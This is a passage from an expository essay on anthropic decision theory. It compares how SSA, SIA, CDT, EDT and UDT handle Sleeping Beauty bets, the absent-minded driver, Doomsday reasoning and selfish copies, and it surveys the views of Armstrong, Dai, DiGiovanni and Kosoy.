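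Pairing EDT with 1/2 is not always safe either. In *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists* (2017), Conitzer constructed a Dutch book for a variant of the problem and argued that it works against anyone who follows EDT, halfer or thirder. Halfers who follow EDT can also overpay in a variant known as Technicolor Beauty, where Beauty finds a piece of coloured paper at each waking. On tails she finds red on one day and blue on the other, and on heads she finds one colour, with an equal chance of either. Many halfers discard the worlds that their evidence excludes and keep the ratios of the rest. Seeing red excludes half of the heads cases and none of the tails cases, so this rule gives tails a probability of 2/3. If Beauty also takes her choice on seeing red as evidence of her choice on seeing blue, she counts two coupons on tails and pays up to £4/5. Conitzer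 found another fault in the rule in *A Devastating Example for the Halfer Rule* (2015). A Beauty who follows it and sees one of two fair coins must think they probably landed differently, whichever face she sees.

These prices are all based on the assumption that Beauty should maximise the expected value of her bets. Abramowitz (2025), in *Sleeping Kelly*, rejects that assumption and considers betting strategies that are optimal in the long run. He finds that the best strategy is the same whether Beauty chooses it beforehand or on waking, and that following it protects thirders, but not halfers, from Dutch books.

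### When CDT with SIA finds the best policy

The agreement between CDT with SIA and the best advance plan extends well beyond coupons. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, studied it through the case of an absent-minded driver. The driver gets home by taking the second exit from a highway, which is worth 4. The first exit leads to a disastrous area, worth 0, and driving past both leads to a motel, worth 1. He can't tell the exits apart or remember whether he has already passed one. If he continues at each exit with probability *p*, his average payoff is

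4*p*(1 − *p*) + *p*² = 4*p* − 3*p*².

The best value of *p* is 2/3, with a payoff of 4/3. A driver who follows this plan reaches the second exit two thirds as often as the first, so under SIA he is at the first with probability 3/5. Under CDT, he treats his choice at the other exit as fixed. Leaving now is worth 2/5 × 4 = 8/5. Continuing is worth 3/5 × (1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1) + 2/5 × 1, which is also 8/5, so he has no reason to abandon the plan. With halfer probabilities of 2/3 for the first exit and 1/3 for the second, continuing would be worth 5/3 and leaving only 4/3, so he would abandon the plan.

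Piccione and Rubinstein proved that an optimal plan always passes this test when the driver's beliefs follow SIA. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, restate the theorem and explain why it holds. A slight increase in *p* affects the choice at both exits. Its total effect is the sum of the effects at each exit, weighted by how often the driver gets there, and SIA weights the exits in the same way. CDT with SIA therefore computes a positive multiple of the average payoff's slope, which here is 4 − 6*p*. At the best policy, no small change has a positive slope.

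The converse is false, because a policy can pass the test without being the best, so the slogan "UDT = CDT + SIA" is too strong. If the payoffs are 1 for the first exit, 0 for the second and 2 for the motel, the best policy is always to continue. But a driver who plans always to leave will conclude that he is at the first exit, and that if he continues he will leave at the second and get nothing. CDT with SIA therefore allows him to leave and get 1, while a UDT agent compares whole policies and gets 2.

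EDT with halfer probabilities is a stricter test than CDT with SIA. According to *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023), every optimal policy passes the EDT test, and every policy that passes the EDT test also passes the CDT test, but the reverse is not true in either case. EDT rejects the plan of always leaving, because the driver would take continuing now as evidence that he continues at both exits. It can still accept a suboptimal policy when an agent has to coordinate between situations that the agent can tell apart. In one of the paper's games, a policy worth 1 passes because no change in a single situation improves it, although changing the choices in both situations would raise the payoff to 5/4. Dai's 2009 version of UDT had much the same fault, which he repaired by making the agent choose a whole policy.

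*The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games* (2024) notes that the best of the policies that pass either test are optimal, so an agent could in principle find an optimal policy by comparing all those that pass. But Tewolde and colleagues proved that finding an optimal policy is NP-hard, which means no efficient general method is known. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) therefore looks for policies that pass the CDT test, which suits optimisation algorithms better.

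These theorems apply to exact copies. Cooper and colleagues also consider predictors, as in Newcomb's problem, where an agent can take an opaque box alone or together with a box containing $1,000. A predictor put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it expected the agent to take only that box. CDT normally recommends taking both. But if the agent thinks there is an even chance that it is a simulation run by the predictor, taking one box is worth 1/2 × $1,000,000 − 1/2 × $1,000 = $499,500 more. The method extends to predictors whose behaviour varies continuously with the agent's policy. If that behaviour can change abruptly, then in some cases no reasonable theory of self-locating belief always reconciles CDT with the best policy. An agent that chooses its policy directly does not need such a theory.

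### The Presumptuous Philosopher and the Doomsday argument

In Armstrong's version of the Presumptuous Philosopher, the smaller universe contains one such philosopher and the larger contains a trillion trillion. As in Dai's bet between T1 and T2, a total utilitarian accepts extreme odds on the larger universe, up to a trillion trillion to one. Armstrong finds this no stranger than other cases where enormous stakes outweigh tiny probabilities. He thinks people usually imagine the philosopher as selfish, and that a selfish philosopher should accept only even odds, since he collects a single payment if he wins. But this is true only if the philosopher is psychologically selfish. A physically selfish philosopher places no value on universes without him, and he is a trillion trillion times more likely to exist in the larger one. He should therefore accept the same odds as the total utilitarian,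 just as the physically selfish Beauty pays £2/3, but he can't point to anyone else's winnings to make those odds seem reasonable.

The Doomsday argument uses SSA to predict early extinction. Suppose 100 billion people have lived so far, and the final total will be either 200 billion or 200 trillion. A random person has a 1/2 chance of being among the first 100 billion if the total is small, but only 1/2,000 if it is large, so SSA multiplies the odds of the small total by 1,000. SIA cancels this factor by favouring the larger population. Armstrong replaces the question of probability with a choice between two £1 coupons. One pays if event X occurs, which would ensure humanity's survival, and the other pays if an unrelated event Y occurs. Both events have probability *p*, and the total population is Ω if humanity survives and a smaller number, ω, if it does not. To an average utilitarian,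 the X coupon is worth *p*/Ω and the Y coupon is worth *p* × [*p*/Ω + (1 − *p*)/ω]. If *p* is 1/2 and Ω is ten times ω, the Y coupon is worth 5.5 times as much as the X coupon. The average utilitarian prefers Y only because a pound raises the average more in a smaller population, although the choice looks like a bet on doom. A total utilitarian values the coupons equally. Armstrong concludes that we have no reason to fear extinction more than the ordinary probabilities warrant. However, his calculation fixes the probability of survival at *p*, so it would not persuade someone who thinks that being born early is evidence about *p*.

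## Objections about updating, selfish aims and the source of the preferences

Someone who treats being born early in human history as evidence about how long humanity will last is updating on their own place in the world, which neither UDT nor ADT does. In 2009 Eliezer Yudkowsky argued against such updates on the grounds that an agent that thinks ahead would not want its own copies to make them.

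### The red and green rooms

In Yudkowsky's example, a "coin toss" depends on a digit of pi that you don't know. An experimenter makes twenty copies of you. On heads, 18 wake in green rooms and 2 in red rooms, and on tails the numbers are reversed. You wake in a green room. The experimenter asks everyone in a green room whether to give $1 to each copy in a green room and take $3 from each copy in a red one, and will do so only if they all say yes. You care equally about all the copies.

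If everyone agrees, the copies together gain 18 × $1 − 2 × $3 = $12 on heads and lose 18 × $3 − 2 × $1 = $52 on tails. Before the experiment, the policy of saying yes in a green room is therefore worth

1/2 × 12 − 1/2 × 52 = −20 dollars.

On heads, nine tenths of the copies wake in green rooms, and on tails one tenth do. Someone who updates on seeing green gives heads a probability of 9/10, and saying yes now appears to be worth

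9/10 × 12 − 1/10 × 52 = 5.60 dollars.

So you would want your copies to refuse an offer that they will accept. SIA and SSA both lead to this result if SSA's reference class contains all the copies, because there are twenty copies whether the coin lands heads or tails.

The same conflict arises in a second version, where the copies care only about paperclips and not about one another. A unanimous yes creates one paperclip on heads and destroys three on tails. Beforehand the policy is worth −1 paperclip, but after updating it seems to be worth +0.6. Bostrom suggested to Yudkowsky that each copy might count only its share of the responsibility, which is 1/18 on heads and 1/2 on tails. The value of a yes is then 9/10 × 1/18 − 1/10 × 3/2 = −0.1, so the copies refuse. The division exactly cancels the update, because the update weighted each outcome by the number of copies who now share the responsibility.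 Yudkowsky said he found this solution distasteful.

The same problem arises without copying. A commenter imagined twenty people who each draw a marble from a bucket that holds either 18 green marbles and 2 red or 2 green and 18 red. Everyone who draws a green marble then gets the same offer. The calculation is the same as before, yet a person who draws a green marble surely should be 90% confident that the bucket is mostly green. Dai and others took the example as evidence against basing decisions on Bayesian updating in general. One could draw the more modest conclusion that people with green marbles should be 90% confident and still refuse the offer, because they are making a single decision together.

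Yudkowsky also worried that, without anthropic updating, he saw no way to conclude that he wasn't a Boltzmann brain, a mind that forms by chance out of random matter and has false memories. Dai answered that a UDT agent doesn't need to decide which kind it is, since its decision procedure runs in both Boltzmann brains and ordinary ones. It can note that most of the good its choice could do would happen around the ordinary brains. That is enough for acting sensibly, but it doesn't tell the agent which kind of brain it has.

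### A defence of updating

Anthony DiGiovanni (2024), in *In defense of anthropically updating EDT*, argues that these cases give no reason to change one's beliefs. He grants that EDT combined with SIA produces strange bets, such as Beauty paying £4/5 for a coupon. But the trouble arises only for an agent who follows EDT and cares about others who have the same evidence. A selfish agent can update without counting anything twice, and so can a follower of CDT. DiGiovanni finds it bizarre that someone's confidence about a coin should depend on how altruistic they are, or on how much weight they give to non-causal correlations. Few people are certain of EDT, and it is unclear how much someone who is 60% sure of it should update.

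The paperclip version suggests that "altruism" is too narrow a name for the second condition, since any goal the copies share satisfies it. This correction doesn't affect the point about belief.

DiGiovanni also denies that Dutch books are a problem. On Sunday, Beauty can see that a pair of bets will lose her money however the coin lands, so she will commit to refusing the second if she can. If she can't, she has only the second bet to consider when she wakes, and she believes tails is likely enough to make it a good one. This is consistent, but it means that she wants to bind her later self and loses money when she can't.

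Refusing to update can also lead you to accept bad bets. In another of DiGiovanni's examples, ten people enter a room with their eyes closed. On heads, one of them, chosen at random, gets a red jacket, and on tails all ten do. Suppose everyone in red may take a bet that wins $5 on heads and loses $1 on tails. You find yourself in red and care only about your own money. If you keep heads at 1/2, the bet seems to be worth 1/2 × 5 − 1/2 × 1 = $2. But before anyone handed out the jackets, you had a 1/20 chance of winning and a 1/2 chance of losing, so a policy of accepting was worth 1/20 × 5 − 1/2 × 1 = −$0.25. Updating on the jacket lowers the probability of heads to 1/11, so you rightly refuse the bet.

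A UDT agent with the same aims, fixed in advance, would also refuse, because it compares policies from the start. The example therefore counts against people who neither update nor choose whole policies. DiGiovanni notes that an agent who chooses policies this way acts the same whichever rule it uses for anthropic beliefs. He disputes the further claim that such beliefs have no justification apart from the decisions they lead to.

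His own justification starts from the probability that I would observe *x* if the world were *w*:

P(I observe *x* | *w*) = P(I exist | *w*) × (observers in *w* who observe *x*) / (all observers in *w*).

If I was certain to exist in any world suitable for me, the first factor is 1 and the formula gives SSA, with all observers as the reference class. If my chance of existing rises in proportion to the number of observers, the first factor cancels the denominator and the formula gives SIA. Both results assume that, given that I exist, I am equally likely to be any observer in the world. DiGiovanni calls this assumption plausible but has some sympathy for the alternative, that I was always going to be the person I am. A commenter complained that he had simply assumed the crucial step. Even with that assumption, the choice between SSA and SIA depends on how likely I was to exist, and DiGiovanni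 offers two natural answers but doesn't choose between them.

In *How to not do decision theory backwards*, DiGiovanni (2026) argues that a strong feeling about what to do in a particular case is not itself a reason for doing it. Such feelings can help people find reasons, but those reasons must be convincing on their own. He is wary of functional decision theory, a relative of UDT, because he thinks many of its supporters adopted the idea that a person is an algorithm in order to justify cooperating with a copy. His standard would also rule out rejecting SIA merely because the Presumptuous Philosopher sounds absurd.

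### Can anthropics do without values?

A commenter on LessWrong similarly objected to Armstrong that anthropics and morality are separate subjects, and that a theory of anthropics should not have to mention morality. Armstrong replied that he did not think anthropic probabilities meant anything by themselves. An ordinary probability expresses what I expect to see, and a penalty for wrong predictions makes this precise. Once there are copies of me, it is no longer clear who "I" refers to, and someone has to decide how to combine the copies' penalties.

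The choice matters here as it did for Sleeping Beauty's coupons. Suppose she states a probability for tails at each waking, and her penalty is the square of her error. Her best answer is 2/3 if she adds the penalties from both wakings and 1/2 if she averages them.

Another participant defended Armstrong with a case that involves no copies. Agent A guesses how a fair coin fell. A correct guess of heads pays A $100, and a correct guess of tails pays $100 each to two strangers, B and C. What A should guess depends on how much A cares about strangers, and nobody thinks this is a defect in decision theory. But A's probability for heads is 1/2 whatever A cares about, so probability and preferences are separate here, as the first commenter wanted. Armstrong makes the stronger claim that with copies there is no such probability to separate from preferences. His argument works if probabilities get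 their meaning from penalties or bets, which DiGiovanni, who regards beliefs as basic, would not accept.

### What repeated copying would show

Others thought experience could supply the missing probability. One participant in a discussion with Dai could not accept that anthropic questions have no determinate answer. He argued that anyone who was copied many times would surely observe some frequencies, and he asked what determined them. He suggested that it might be the algorithm running in a copy's brain, or even the thickness of the silicon in the computer running the copy.

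Dai replied that an outside observer could already say which copies would remember which frequencies, and he asked what else the experiment could reveal. He also described a case in which the remembered frequency is a bad guide. In each round, a machine turns one person into three, labelled A, B and C, who guess whether they are A. They then learn their labels, and the machine makes one more copy of each, who eats a cake if the guess was right. The experimenter then deletes everyone except the original A, who goes on to the next round and remembers having been A every time. Yet guessing "not A" is the better policy, because two copies eat cake each round instead of one.

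The objector called the deletions cheating. If we count everyone who learns a label, only a third learn that they are A, and using that frequency as the probability leads to the better bet. His correction is fair, but it requires deciding whom to count, which is where SSA and SIA differ.

The objector's better argument was about ordinary coin tosses. If these also split observers, as they do on some interpretations of physics, then some versions of us see only heads, yet in practice we find steady frequencies. Another participant replied that the versions with strange experiences exist but have very little weight. The objector asked what this weight could be if not an amount of reality. UDT does not answer this question, since it takes the weights of worlds as given.

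*UDT can learn anthropic probabilities* (2018) tries to reconcile the two sides with a repeated game. In each round there is a small chance, at odds of 1 to *N*, that an event turns the player into *N*² copies. Otherwise the player remains one person. Beforehand, the player chooses between a dollar for each copy if the event happens and a dollar if it doesn't. Everyone who exists at the end of a round remembers the past rounds and plays the next.

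With *N* = 10, copying has a probability of 1/11 and produces 100 copies. SSA leaves the odds at 10 to 1 against being copied, while SIA multiplies the odds of copying by 100, making them 10 to 1 in favour. Suppose a UDT agent values each person at the end of the game by the average of the probabilities that SSA and SIA give to being that person. Each round with copying multiplies the ratio of a player's SIA weight to their SSA weight by ten, and each round without copying divides it by ten.

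| Rounds with copying | Rounds without | SIA weight to SSA weight | Better bet next time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 100 : 1 | copying |
| 4 | 4 | 1 : 1 | either |
| 3 | 5 | 1 : 100 | no copying |

For a player in the first row, a bet on copying benefits future people with a combined weight of 100 × 10/11 + 1 × 1/11 = 91. The other bet benefits people with a combined weight of 100 × 1/11 + 1 × 10/11 = 10. The player therefore bets on copying, just as a Bayesian would who started undecided between SIA and SSA and learned from experience. The agent's values never change, but each choice mostly affects people who matter under one of the two rules, and the agent can tell which rule from its memories.

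This is an answer to the suspicion that a UDT agent must ignore anthropic evidence, but it does not show which rule is true, because the game always produces some players whose memories fit SIA and others whose memories fit SSA. If many people played, most of the players at the end would believe SIA, while most of the original people would have descendants who mostly believed SSA. A commenter pointed out that one can make an agent imitate almost any kind of learning, including kinds that break the rules of probability, by choosing the weights on different histories. The half-and-half valuation was also an assumption. One could just as well give a third of the weight to the view that a person continues only in their original body, and some players would then appear to learn that view.

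### Selfish copies

All these calculations require the agent to decide in advance how much each person matters. People do not seem to care about themselves in that way. They have indexical values, such as wanting a cake for "me", and "me" refers to a different person when each copy says it.

UDT's utility function cannot express such a wish, because it assigns values to complete execution histories. A history can include the fact that the copy in room 7 eats a cake, but not the fact that this copy is me. Two copies with the same utility function must rank the histories in the same order, so they cannot each put themselves first. The function can still treat copies unequally. It might count the copy in room 7 double, as long as every copy accepts this and the weights do not change with what an agent observes. Armstrong's two kinds of selfish Beauty do have aims that differ between copies,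 so he needed an additional principle for them.

Dai regards the conflict as a problem for indexical values as well as for UDT. In a comment on his earlier post *Where do selfish values come from?*, he imagines an egoist who is about to be copied. One of the copies will choose between one unit of pleasure for itself and two units for the other copy. Before the copying, the egoist prefers the second option because it may become either copy, but the copy that makes the choice will prefer the first. An egoist who foresees this would want to become a different kind of agent before being copied, so these values are not reflectively consistent.

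The post describes three ways to build a selfish agent. The first agent values only its own perceptions. The second has a fixed utility function that contains a detailed description of the agent. The third starts by caring about everyone and, with each observation, stops caring about those who have not observed the same thing. Only the second is reflectively consistent, and humans are not born with such a description. A commenter suggested that a pointer could replace the description, just as a memory address refers to whatever the computer using it has stored there. Pointers explain how a brain can refer to itself without a description, but after copying, the same pointer refers to two different people and the conflict returns.

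A person who noticed this might freeze their present selfish values into a fixed utility function. Or they might decide that it was a mistake to let observations narrow their concern, and rewind their values to an earlier stage. Someone who rewinds to before their first observation is no longer selfish at all. Dai did not know which course was right, or whether people should just keep their inconsistent values.

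The same difficulty came up in 2024, when Dai and DiGiovanni discussed updating. Dai argued that most agents will eventually descend from ones that chose to stop updating, and that it would be odd if updating were correct and almost nobody did it. DiGiovanni answered that those agents were bound by their predecessors and he was not, so he has no reason to imitate them. Dai then asked which prior a person should go back to. Someone who decides today to stop updating could use today's beliefs as their prior, or the beliefs they had at fifteen, because they would have made the same decision then if they had known about it. DiGiovanni saw no mistake in his present perspective.

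Dai has admitted that he has no reply to an indexically selfish person who made no commitment in time and now acts in their own interest, unless someone can show that the person's values are wrong. Such a person could adopt UDT from that moment on, with a utility function that counts only the copies in their present situation. But Dai thought this would be a different and perhaps alien kind of selfishness.

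### Where the preferences come from

By 2023 Dai had mostly given up decision theory for metaphilosophy, the study of what philosophical problems are and how people solve them. *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (Dai, 2023) lists the problems he left unsolved. The first is indexical values, and the third is his own 2009 claim that different approaches to anthropic reasoning are really different preferences. He wrote that this claim "seems to sidestep the problem", and asked whether it was true and where the preferences were supposed to come from.

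Dai said in the comments that he knew of no good reason to think the claim false. But calling something a preference does not settle the question until we know either that there are no right answers about such preferences or what the right answers are. Turning anthropic problems into ethical ones may even have made them harder, since he did not think people had a good record of solving ethical problems.

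Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematics of AI alignment, disputed the post's statement that most of the problems are "wide open". Her own theory, infra-Bayesian physicalism, describes agents that are part of the physical world and reason with sets of probability distributions instead of a single one. Such an agent can care only about its own observations, but if several copies exist together, they all value one another equally. Kosoy did not think this made the theory unfit for humans. She argued that committing beforehand to care about one's copies is always sensible, and she considers failing to do so a lapse of rationality. She compared it to the impatience that makes people break their own plans, in which a person's earlier and later selves disagree.

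Her theory also gives definite answers in anthropic cases, but she called them bizarre. They follow from a "monotonicity principle". Applied literally to humans, this principle would mean that experiences worse than death don't count and that among several copies only the best-off matter. She hoped to find a version of the theory without it, and acknowledged that anthropics might then become a matter of preference again. Another possibility was that humans are not agents of this type and could learn by observation which copy they were, though the laws of physics would not determine the answer.

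Dai replied that he was still comfortable calling the questions "wide open", because in his experience philosophical approaches that look close to success tend to run into new problems. Kosoy conceded that the questions were open but maintained that progress since UDT had supported the intuition behind it, though not any of its early formal versions. Her own account of anthropics supports Dai's caution, because its definite answers come from the principle she would most like to remove.

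Dai has nevertheless continued to use the approach. In 2010 he advised people who might be living in a computer simulation to think of themselves as all of their copies, inside and outside simulations, and to decide for all of them at once, instead of assigning a probability to being simulated. He mostly prioritized the copies outside, whose actions could have larger effects. Some fifteen years later he wrote that he had come to see the two groups as about equally important. He now expects more simulations, run for more reasons, and is less hopeful about what people can achieve outside them. He also mentioned that he has been lucky in life in ways that seem more likely in a simulation.

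This last reason can be put in UDT's terms, although it looks like the kind of update that UDT was meant to replace. A person's good fortune is part of the input to their decision procedure, and if simulations contain more of the runs with that input, they also contain more of the choice's effects. Dai still had to judge for himself how much those effects matter compared with effects outside simulations, and he described the result as only his best guess.
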